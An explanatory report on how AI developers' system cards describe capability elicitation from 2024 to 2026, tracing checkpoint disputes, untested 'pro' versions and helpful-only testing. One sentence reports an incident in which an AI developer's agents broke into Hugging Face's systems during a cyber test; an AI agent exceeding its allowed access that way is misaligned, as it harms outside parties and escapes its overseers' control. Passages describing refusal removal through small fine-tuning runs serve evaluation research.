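# Whether outside criticism changed how AI developers report capability elicitation in system cards, 2024 to 2026

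## What system cards say about elicitation, and how a change can be traced to criticism

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name. Google prefers "model card", which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes as a simple, structured overview of a model's design and evaluation. Google DeepMind also published a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro. From 2024 on, developers used the test results in these documents to argue that a new model was safe enough to release. Outside critics answered that the tests drew out less than the models could do, and that the cards hid how the testing was done. Cards from late 2026 differ from cards from 2024, and the question for this report is whether the criticism caused the changes.

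The answer matters mostly to people who have only the system card to go on. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a personal-website essay covering several of the same documents, says an outside reader should be able to follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, then to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader has only a summary of the company's own judgement.

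### Why a low score can mislead

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking computer networks. Testers cannot let a model do the real thing, so they use stand-in tasks. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about tests he developed with a team at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) gave the examples of persuading a person to give $20 to charity and judging whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. He also said it is very hard to support the claim developers want to make with such tests, that a model will not be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions.

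Suppose a developer sets a model twenty exercises in breaking into practice servers. It allows one attempt at each and gives the model no way to run commands. The model solves two. A second team then gives the same model a command line and ten attempts per exercise, and the model solves fifteen. The model is the same in both tests. The fifteen successes prove that it can break into those fifteen servers, while most of the eighteen earlier failures proved only that the first test was weak. (The second team's five failures may prove no more than that either.)

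In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out everything the model can do. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of one class of memory flaw on CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests from Meta. Google's Project Naptime then built better software around the same model, which exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

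Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception to this argument, which would otherwise make every reassuring card worthless. If the worry is misuse by people, testers need only find more of what the model can do than an attacker would. They can do this by using versions of the model that attackers cannot obtain, as long as the developer keeps the model from being stolen. Barnett and Thiergart thought that the testing of 2024 fell short of this standard. They also thought that no such standard helps with a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, since the model might use abilities that no tester had found.

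Elicitation is the work done to get a model to show its full ability on a test, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less than the model can do. Testers can also overstate a model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published guidance for outside testers called *Best Practice*. It warns against tuning prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, because the score then reflects the tuning as well as the model. It advises testers to keep 20 to 30% of the questions back for the final run.

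Elicitation matters most when a developer concludes that a model is not dangerous enough to need stronger protection. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model had reached the company's highest level of concern for cyberattacks, a finding that better elicitation could not have overturned. The same month, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, partly because it still had weaknesses that Anthropic had counted as disqualifying in an earlier model. Because the conclusion about novel weapons relies on what the model failed to do, it is only as reliable as the effort that went into getting the model past those weaknesses.

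### The working vocabulary

Most disputes about elicitation concern a handful of choices that a tester makes, and each choice has its own term.

A helpful-only model is a version of a model that follows instructions and does not refuse harmful requests. Testers want one because a refusal is scored as a failure, even though it doesn't show whether the model could do the task. Testers can go further with task-specific fine-tuning, in which they train the model on one kind of task to see how strong a dangerous ability can become.

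A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The command line in the invented example is a very small part of a scaffold.

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a model's state saved at one point in training. The released model is one of many checkpoints, and a developer that tests an earlier one may publish scores for a weaker model than the one it released. This was the complaint in the dispute over OpenAI's o1 system card.

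Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In the example, the first team measured a pass@1 of 10%, and the second team measured a pass@10 of 75%.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI stated one in *Path to Astra*, a post from shortly before the launch. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.

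A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a model using access the developer grants. The best known are METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that was called the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in 2024.

### Good practice as critics saw it in September 2024

A before-and-after comparison needs a "before". A convenient one is the list that Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, compiled for AI Lab Watch, his project for tracking what developers do about safety. He asked developers to:

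- publish their results, and their questions and methods too, unless these are themselves dangerous, in which case they should publish a small sample and share the rest privately;
- test a helpful-only model with no filters running;
- let the model reason step by step, and give it tools such as a web browser and a way to run code;
- allow many attempts where a real attacker would have them;
- read the records of failed runs, and fix failures that come from a broken test rather than from the model;
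- give outside evaluators the same kind of access before release, and let them publish what they find.

He would let a developer keep its scaffold secret as long as it showed that the scaffold was strong. The developer could run the same model in the best public scaffold, or run its own scaffold on a well-known coding benchmark where others had already set a baseline, and compare the scores. He listed training on similar tasks only as a bonus. A commenter under the post disagreed sharply, saying that such training was a standard technique and that a tester who skipped it probably did not want to see the model's full ability.

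Stein-Perlman also accepted weak elicitation in one case, where a developer sets its warning threshold so far below the dangerous level that a sloppy test can still trigger it in time. But he noted that the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict, so a developer cannot easily know how much margin is enough.

He ranked Google DeepMind first, OpenAI second and Anthropic level with OpenAI or just behind, with Meta far below them and everyone else further down. DeepMind came out best on the range of threats covered and on openness about methods. It came out worst on sharing models with outside evaluators before release, which all three did poorly. The ranking deserves little weight. He endorsed it only weakly and thought that what he had left out, especially the quality of the individual tests, might matter more than everything he had counted, because he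 considered one good test better than many bad ones.

Even a careful outsider could get basic facts about a company's testing wrong. Stein-Perlman had credited Anthropic with letting its models reason step by step during tests, based on its documents and conversations with its staff. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had used neither this technique nor best-of-n, in which the tester keeps the best of several answers. Stein-Perlman then corrected the entry.

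Stein-Perlman wrote in the post that his recommendations already existed but had not been collected in one place before. A developer that later adopted one of them could therefore have taken the idea from him, an evaluator, a research paper or its own staff.

### How to tell influence from coincidence

The strongest evidence that criticism changed a system card is a statement by the developer that it acted on the criticism, but the change must also have been made. For example, after Project Naptime showed how little effort had gone into CyberSecEval 2, Meta acknowledged the point in CyberSecEval 3 but, according to Stein-Perlman, still did no elicitation.

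Developers sometimes state a cause for a change, and it isn't always outside criticism. In the Astra card, OpenAI tied its strict new controls on training and evaluations to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test. In November 2026 Anthropic announced two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, after longer testing with new types of evaluation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that Dianne Penn, a manager at Anthropic, linked the extra testing to "pacing", which Anthropic's chief executive had urged on the industry in September. Outside criticism may have contributed to either change, but neither statement is evidence that it did.

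The next strongest evidence is a change that closely matches a criticism and soon follows it. Closeness counts for more than speed. Higher scores in the next card after a critic asks for "better elicitation" could have many explanations, but coincidence is less likely when a critic asks for one particular comparison and the next card includes it while no other developer's does. Speed is weaker evidence because developers now publish so often that some card will soon follow any criticism. Google DeepMind, for example, lists sixteen Gemini cards dated 2026. Anthropic's disclosure of October 2024 belongs at this middle level. It came within weeks of Stein-Perlman's list and named two techniques on it, but Anthropic was rewriting its safety policy that same month and may well have found the gap in its own review.

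The weakest evidence is a change that merely came later. Three other explanations are usually available:

- **Law.** The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible.
- **Company policy.** Anthropic explained in the card for Claude Opus 4.1 that its policy required no new tests for so small an upgrade, and that the ones it ran were voluntary. Policies also move: Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its safety framework since May 2024.
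- **Rising capability.** A developer whose model can break into well-defended systems has reasons of its own to test it harder and to write more about the result.

These explanations do not always rule out the influence of critics. Criticism can reach a card through a law or policy it helped shape, and the card will then show the requirement but not who first asked for it. Such influence is real, but the cards alone cannot establish it.

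If a developer changes a system card without crediting a critic, the omission doesn't show whether criticism prompted the change. A company that gave way to a critic has reasons not to say so, since giving credit would admit that its earlier testing fell short and invite further demands. A company that changed a card for its own reasons has no critic to name. The logs in which developers record later edits to their cards illustrate the problem. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI rewrote parts of the card's alignment section to say more about the limits of the evidence. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 card to clarify that the company still did not train on the model's written-out reasoning. Both edits read like replies to somebody, but the logs record only what changed, without naming anyone.

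Even a developer's description of its own change needs checking. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a long critical reading of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had presented a new, harder-to-reach biological threshold as a clarification in the card but called the same change a revision in its policy document.

### The cards compared

Ten system cards from the three developers cover the period, including some published soon after the criticism and those for the main releases of autumn 2026.

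| Developer | Model | Date of card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 (card for the preview version: September 2024) |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | May 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025, updated 27 June 2025 |
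| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | updated 13 October 2026 |

Google published the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card after releasing the model; Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company had yet to publish one. With the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind announced that it was including more essential information than before, citing the needs of developers who build on the model.

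The GPT-5 and Astra cards are thirteen months apart, and the Claude 4 and Opus 5.5 cards are sixteen months apart. New laws, new policies and much stronger models arrived in those gaps, so a difference between two such cards is weak evidence that criticism had an influence, unless a card from in between dates the change more narrowly. Scores are also less comparable than they look. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. The release-day card is therefore the record of what a developer knew and disclosed about a model at the time.

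## Which version of the model is tested

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release. The model gets most of its knowledge in the long first phase of training, from huge amounts of text. In post-training, the developer then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Careful testing can take weeks, so a developer that wants results by launch day must either stop changing the model during testing or give testers a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and continue training.

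Relying on tests of an earlier version isn't necessarily careless. Testers who get an early checkpoint and plenty of time may find more than testers who get the final model and three days. If the two versions are nearly the same, or if the scores are far below the danger level, the difference may not matter. But readers can judge this only if they know which version each test used and what the developer changed afterwards. OpenAI didn't explain this for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the omission started a public dispute in December 2024.

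### The o1 card, 5 to 19 December 2024

OpenAI published the o1 system card on 5 December, the day it released the model. It partly disclosed that it had tested an earlier version, although critics soon wrote as if it had concealed this. In the section on preparedness tests, the dangerous-capability evaluations that OpenAI's own policy calls for, OpenAI (2024) described the tested model as "near-final" and warned that the released model's scores might differ. Elsewhere it wrote that METR had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint of o1". It did not name these checkpoints, explain how the released model differed from them, or state which version it had used in the tests on refusals, jailbreaks and false answers.

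The results were puzzling because o1 often did no better than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September, and sometimes did worse. The cybersecurity tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden piece of text. With twelve attempts at each exercise, o1 solved 46% of the high-school exercises, 13% of the university ones and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview.

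Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, complained on release day that OpenAI's own benchmarks made o1 look worse than the preview in many ways. He guessed that OpenAI had cut the model's thinking time to make it more usable. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and was "not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better". In another thread, roon wrote that the preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions.

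Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced these exchanges in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He had already drafted a long review of the card when he realised that much of the card might describe a different model, and he had to rewrite the review. On the morning of 11 December he sent OpenAI the draft and asked which parts of the card reflected the full o1 or o1 pro, a higher-compute version, and how the company would handle the matter in future. By the afternoon of 13 December he had received no substantive reply, and he published.

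OpenAI launched an improved o1 on 17 December 2024. Two days later, it added a section called "Scope of testing" to the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024). There it named two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release, and divided the tests between them.

| Tests | Version given in the original card | Version given in the amended card |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, false answers, bias | None | Release version |
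| Safety of the model's written-out reasoning | o1-preview, in the descriptions of the tests | Release version, though the descriptions still give o1-preview |
| External red teaming (outsiders probing for risks) | Various snapshots, October to early December | Near-final checkpoint |
| METR's evaluation | An earlier checkpoint | An earlier checkpoint |
| Preparedness tests | A near-final model | Near-final checkpoint |

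The second row appears to contain a mistake. OpenAI assigned the tests of written-out reasoning to the release version, but the amended card still describes two that used o1-preview: a search for deception in 100,000 responses and a check of reasoning summaries. The new section also does not identify which "version of the o1 model" the American and British AI safety institutes had tested.

In footnote B to the amendment, OpenAI explained that the card covers only the two named checkpoints, not the model of 17 December or any later update. In footnote C, it recorded that it had added the section on 19 December. Only that footnote dates the change, since the top of the page still reads "Updated: December 5, 2024". OpenAI also rewrote the passage on safeguards, which now cites a paper with an access date of 21 December, but no footnote records that edit.

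The amendment gave readers more information about the tests but left the capture-the-flag scores unchanged. It also showed that the critics had been partly wrong. Zvi had concluded that OpenAI ran the refusal tests on a different checkpoint from the released o1. He noticed that o1 had regressed on StrongReject, a set of known jailbreaks, and hoped that the released version had reversed this. According to OpenAI, those scores came from the released version, so the product had the weakness he saw.

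He found METR's results more alarming than OpenAI's, and he had also assumed that METR tested the final model. METR corrected him, saying that it too had tested an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI had stated in the original card. METR had found that this checkpoint performed about as well as people given two hours per task. It did not consider even this a good upper bound, partly because so many of the failures looked spurious.

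### How much the version mattered

Someone asked roon why OpenAI had not tested the current version and revised the card. Roon replied that rapid progress meant the company had to write more of these cards, and that preparedness tests were a way to certify that a model is not dangerous, "rather than strict capability evaluations for showcasing".

The version tested matters more for safety claims than for advertising, not less. Advertising a model with scores from a weaker checkpoint harmlessly undersells it, but a company that uses those scores to certify the model as safe may be certifying something it has not tested. Roon had said in the same discussion that the released o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way.

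The defence is stronger if it rests on how far o1 was below the limit for release. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed release of any model that scored Medium or below after safety training, and OpenAI had rated o1 Low for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. If either rating was one level too low, the correct rating would still have allowed release. Zvi thought o1 might deserve Medium in more areas but said he would be surprised by High. He was more worried that testing an outdated checkpoint of a later model with weak elicitation could produce a Medium rating when the true level was High.

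In the amended card, OpenAI instead argued that the near-final checkpoint and the release shared the same base model, and that the changes between them were incremental improvements in following formats and instructions. It had therefore "determined" that the earlier results still applied.

The released version of o1 might well have done better on the cybersecurity tests than the version OpenAI tested, because OpenAI improved the model's instruction-following between the test and the release. The tests included capture-the-flag exercises in which a model had up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. A model that gets the format of a command wrong or loses track of an instruction can fail such an exercise however much it knows about hacking. OpenAI itself said that o1 scored lower than o1-preview largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions.

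The release version might not have done much better. If the improvement had only brought o1 back to the preview's level, the rating would presumably have stayed Low, because OpenAI had rated the preview Low too. OpenAI could have found out by rerunning the exercises on the release version, but it added no such run to the card.

Later changes to a model can also lower its score, so an outsider can't assume that a later version scores higher than an earlier one. OpenAI's PersonQA test asks for facts about people. In the o1 card, o1 answered 55% of the questions correctly, and its rate of false answers was 20%. Four months later, in the o3 card, OpenAI reported 47% and 16% for the latest version of o1. It warned there, as it later did in the Astra card, that such figures might "vary slightly" from those at launch. Unless OpenAI had also changed the test, o1's accuracy had dropped eight points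 while its name stayed the same.

### Why OpenAI amended the card

OpenAI gave no reason for adding the section, so the evidence that Zvi's query prompted it is its timing and content. It appeared fourteen days after publication, eight days after his query, and less than a week after he gave up waiting for a reply. The content is stronger evidence than the timing, because Zvi had asked which parts of the card described the model that people could use, and the new section lists which tests were run on which version.

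The main rival explanation is that a newer o1 went on sale on 17 December, which gave OpenAI its own reason to state which model the card described. Footnote B does this, and it would have been enough for that purpose. The launch did not oblige OpenAI to separate the tests on the 5 December release from those on its predecessor, or to argue that the predecessor's results still held. Those were the points in dispute. Criticism therefore explains the content of the edit better than the launch does, though the launch may explain its timing.

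It is harder to say whose criticism prompted the new section. Patel and others had raised the discrepancy in public before Zvi wrote to the company, and roon had already conceded that OpenAI had communicated badly. A few employees embarrassed by the exchange could have produced the same section even if Zvi had never sent his draft. He also got only part of what he asked for. The new section leaves out o1 pro and makes no promise about future cards.

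### Checkpoints in the o3 card and after

The Financial Times took up the subject in April 2025. According to The Decoder, an AI news site that summarised the report, a former technical employee at OpenAI called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company would go on developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. (The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had confined its most demanding fine-tuning tests to older models, which is a separate matter.)

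According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the report's main claim was that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The two complaints are connected, because if the final model exists for only a few days before launch, a tester who needs longer has to start on an earlier version. OpenAI said the versions were nearly identical, which may have been true, but outsiders could not check this without scores from both.

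The o3 card came out later that month. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had run tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, followed by "a final automated eval sweep on the launch candidates". OpenAI thus specified what the final sweep had covered. In the o1 card it had also claimed a final sweep "before model launch", which a reader could easily take for a test of the launched model, but according to the later amendment, the preparedness results came from the near-final checkpoint.

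The new wording still did not make clear which version each test used. An automated sweep excludes tests that need human experts to take part, and a launch candidate is not necessarily the model that is released. OpenAI did label some results individually. For example, it reported that the helpful-only version scored above 20% in every category of questions about planning a biological attack, and that the launch candidates consistently refused the operational planning steps. Elsewhere it was vaguer than it had been in the amended o1 card. It pooled several checkpoints in the results of its red teaming with images, and it did not repeat the "Scope of testing" section or otherwise list the tests run on each version.

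The o3 card does not make clear whether METR received the final launch candidates. OpenAI wrote in general terms that outside assessors had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but a few lines later it wrote that METR had evaluated "earlier checkpoints" over 15 days. METR may have received the launch candidates too late to use them, or only other assessors may have received them.

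OpenAI's later statements don't settle this. In July 2025, the company answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, by repeating the general sentence from the card almost word for word. The answer confirms that OpenAI stood by the claim but adds no evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists "early model checkpoints" among the things the company gives outside evaluators to support their work, although critics had treated testing on early versions as a defect. Early access gives testers more time, but some of their findings may describe a model that nobody else will use.

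The complaints about o1 may have led OpenAI to run the sweep on launch candidates. It would have been a sensible response, and four months was long enough to arrange it. The Financial Times report came too late to have had much effect on the testing, though OpenAI could still have reworded a sentence. But The Decoder also noted that OpenAI credited automation with making its testing more efficient. An automated test takes little effort to repeat on the last version, so a company might do so without outside pressure. The evidence that criticism changed OpenAI's practice is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changed the o1 card.

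Readers can't rely on the dates on OpenAI's website to trace such changes. The web copy of the o3 card is dated 1 March 2024, more than a year before the model came out. It also includes a section on written-out reasoning that OpenAI added in April 2026, although OpenAI dated that addition at the top of the section.

### The untested "pro" versions

OpenAI sells some of its models in a "pro" version that costs more and takes longer to answer. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI explained that gpt-5-thinking-pro is the ordinary gpt-5-thinking run with "parallel test time compute". Generally, this means that the system works on the same question several times at once and then combines the attempts or picks the best.

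Letting a system make several attempts at a problem and select the best answer can greatly improve its results without further training. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, a system that makes eight independent attempts and can always recognise a correct answer will solve it about 94% of the time. Real systems recognise correct answers less reliably, so the gain is smaller, but it can be worth the extra computation.

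OpenAI released o3-pro without its own system card. A commenter in a later discussion attributed to OpenAI the defence that pro is only software on top of a model the company has already tested. On this argument, users could build something similar by querying the ordinary model many times and asking it to choose the best response, so if the ordinary model is safe to release even to people who do that, pro is safe too.

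The argument is sound only if the tests of the ordinary model allowed for that kind of use, as some did. In the capture-the-flag tests for o3, OpenAI counted an exercise as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded, so a pro system that chose among eight similar attempts could not be expected to score higher. Where a test counts only one answer to each question, pro may score considerably higher than the ordinary model.

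Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected to the missing o3-pro card for a different reason. He argued that the document is called a system card because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He added that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should say so. Zvi wanted to see o3-pro's scores on the charts.

Brundage got roughly this in August 2025. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said it considered the safety results for gpt-5-thinking strong proxies for the pro version and had not repeated those tests. It did test the pro version on biology, because parallel computing can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold.

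The exception closely matches Brundage's request, but OpenAI gave its own sound reason for it. A modest gain from parallel attempts could push a model over a threshold if it is already just below, but not if it is far below. The complaints over o3-pro may have led OpenAI to think more carefully about pro versions, but the model's rising ability in biology is enough to explain the extra test.

Critics made the same complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro in the spring of 2026. OpenAI had released it on 5 March together with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" stands for state of the art), Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world at many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. It scored 89.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, compared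 with 85.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mahajan and the co-author could find no public safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro, and they offered to bet that OpenAI had not tested it as thoroughly as Thinking.

They had come across the problem by accident, when they selected GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking for a run of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and spent $6,000 on computing. GPT-5.2 Pro did noticeably better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Opus 4.6 with tools. When they looked for an official score to compare with theirs, they found that OpenAI had not published a system card for GPT-5.2 Pro either.

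After commenters pointed out the history, Mahajan and the co-author put a prominent correction at the top of the post. They acknowledged that the practice went back at least to o3-pro and that others had objected to it before. They also now thought that the pro versions were probably the Thinking models with elaborate software around them, and that they should have looked into this sooner. This considerably weakens the claim in the title, since OpenAI had published safety tests of what was probably the same underlying model. Mahajan and the co-author had said from the start that GPT-5.4 Pro was very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because of the safeguards OpenAI runs around all its models.

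Mahajan and the co-author kept their main complaint, with some justification. OpenAI charges much more for Pro, lists it as a separate model for software developers and presented it as one in the launch announcement, so the company evidently believes Pro can do more. With GPT-5, OpenAI had treated being close to a threshold as a reason to test the pro version in biology. They could not tell whether the same reason applied to GPT-5.4, or whether OpenAI had run such a test without publishing it.

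For GPT-6 Astra's launch benchmarks, by contrast, OpenAI published the best score the model achieved at any level of effort. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that some AI experts saw a risk of inflated marketing in this. The same rule would be prudent in a safety test, because a dangerous user will choose the strongest setting available. The scores would be more useful to outside readers if OpenAI also stated which setting produced each one.

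## Testing without safeguards and after specialised fine-tuning

A developer can get a misleadingly low score by testing the model it is about to release, because that model has learned to refuse some requests and a refusal counts as a failure.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and further train it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenAI, tested it on questions about the stages of making a biological weapon in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After they trained it to stop refusing and gave it extra training in biology, it beat human experts' score of about 20%.

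Partial refusal is harder to notice than complete refusal, which produces a score of zero that looks suspicious. A model that could answer 60 questions out of 100 but refuses half of them at random will score about 30%, which looks like an ordinary mediocre result.

### Making a model that doesn't refuse

Testing a helpful-only model removes this error, and making such a model can take very little training data. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, made several by training Meta's Llama models on only 55 harmful requests and detailed answers to them. One mid-sized Llama model refused 99% of the requests in a standard harmful set before the training and none afterwards. Its score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry fell only from 54% to 52%, so the training had done little damage to its knowledge.

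In the same experiment, that model's refusals on open-ended chemistry questions fell from 80% to 8%, but its accuracy fell from 18% to 15%. If refusals had been hiding knowledge, accuracy should have risen. However, there were only 39 questions, and the automated grader was unreliable. For a smaller Llama model, it recorded 84% refusals and 18% correct answers, which adds up to more than 100%. Bowen and colleagues acknowledged the problem and put more trust in the multiple-choice scores. The gpt-oss result is better evidence that refusals can hide ability.

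Refusals distort biology scores far more than cybersecurity scores. In Wallace and colleagues' cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss never refused and OpenAI's o3 refused 0.7% of the time, so they used the ordinary o3 for comparison rather than a helpful-only version. A developer that leaves helpful-only results out of the cybersecurity part of a card may therefore be omitting very little information, provided that it reports the refusal rate.

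### The request for results before and after safeguards

In a March 2025 paper, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argued that developers should report both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. Pre-mitigation results come from a version of the model that refuses nothing. They estimate what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards by jailbreaking the model, misusing a service that lets customers fine-tune it, or stealing it. Post-mitigation results come from the model with its refusal training and filters in place, and they measure how well those safeguards work.

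Either set can mislead without the other. A model with no dangerous knowledge may be safe to release even if it complies with half of all harmful requests, but the developer should learn that the safeguards are weak before using them on a more capable successor. If a model has extensive dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses harmful requests, it may be safe to offer through the developer's own servers but unsafe to release for download.

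Bowen and colleagues went through what six companies had published. They gave no percentages, but their descriptions can be set out company by company.

| Company | Model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Yes, with scores | Yes, with scores |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, as thresholds crossed or not | No |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but no refusal rates |
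| Meta | Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2 | No | A cursory test |
| DeepSeek | V3 | No | No |

Only OpenAI had clearly reported results for models both with and without safeguards. Three companies gave no results for models without safeguards, and two gave none for models with them. Meta's public statement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was a single sentence that did not make clear whether the model tested had safeguards.

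Even when a company had tested an unrestricted model, its description could be imprecise. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version without saying how often it still refused. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing. Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data they liked, which made the safeguards trivial to remove and Google's omission more serious.

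Bowen and colleagues tested four models to show what reporting results both with and without safeguards could add. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, bland enough that the models almost never refused them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite these as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge scores, between 70% and 75%. But GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10 to 15%. Judged on knowledge scores alone, o1 and GPT-4o would have seemed equally worrying.

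The experiment provides little evidence of how dangerous any of the four models was. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary dated July 2025, Bowen and colleagues called their 60% cut-off for worrying knowledge arbitrary. At 80%, which they also considered, none of the models would have counted as too knowledgeable to release.

There is a reasonable case against asking developers to test models both with and without safeguards. Developers test a model to support an argument that it is safe, and one convincing argument is enough. Anthropic mostly argued that its models lacked the dangerous ability, and Google that its models refused more often. Bowen and colleagues answered that test results should also help companies and governments plan for stronger models. That is a good reason to want both results, but the objection still mostly holds for a single release, because if the helpful-only version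 can't do the harmful thing, the released model's refusal rate hardly matters at launch.

Google's argument is weaker than Anthropic's on this point. The Gemini 1.5 card left out the results readers needed most. New jailbreaks keep appearing, so a good refusal rate today does not show what an attacker will get out of the model next month.

Bowen and colleagues also considered the danger of the helpful-only model itself, which a developer may have to build specially and then protect from theft. They thought restricted access and good security would deal with this danger.

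### What the developers did before and after the request

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models with few or no refusals before Bowen and colleagues asked for it. OpenAI published the o1 card in December 2024, three months before the paper, and Anthropic's low-refusal tests go back to Claude 3. Stein-Perlman had already put helpful-only testing on his list in September 2024. A draft of the European Union's code of practice also called for developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues noted with approval. Any of these, or the company's own habits, could explain why a later card reports results both with and without safeguards.

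OpenAI continued the practice for biology in its April 2025 o3 card, which listed the helpful-only scores beside the launch candidates' refusals. The helpful-only scores were not reassuring, since all were above 20%, roughly the expert score that Wallace and colleagues gave for questions of this kind. The card came out about a month after the paper, but OpenAI had already done the same for o1 and did not need the paper to prompt it.

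Bowen and colleagues wrongly stated in their July summary that OpenAI had yet to publish a card for Deep Research, a product built on o3 that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI had published the card in February.

Anthropic's wording became clearer in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. The company described testing several "helpful-only" snapshots, which it defined as versions with safeguards and other harmlessness training removed. It also tested several snapshots with their safety training intact and the final release candidate, and the tests covered a wide range of catastrophic risks. "Helpful-only" is a better description than "low-refusal" and may have been a response to the complaint about that term, though it was by then the common name in the field. Testing both kinds of model makes it possible to compare results with and without safety training, but readers can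 do this only if the company publishes the two scores together.

Bowen and colleagues reported their finding about Gemini 1.5 before the Gemini 2.5 Pro card came out. It is a starting point, but determining what Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 4 Argon requires reading the later cards.

### Fine-tuning, and the promise that only OpenAI had made

A helpful-only model will try any task, but nobody has trained it to do dangerous tasks well. Testers supply that training through task-specific fine-tuning, then give the model problems it has not seen. An attacker with the means to train an open-weight model could fine-tune it in the same way, which is a clear reason to test such models after fine-tuning.

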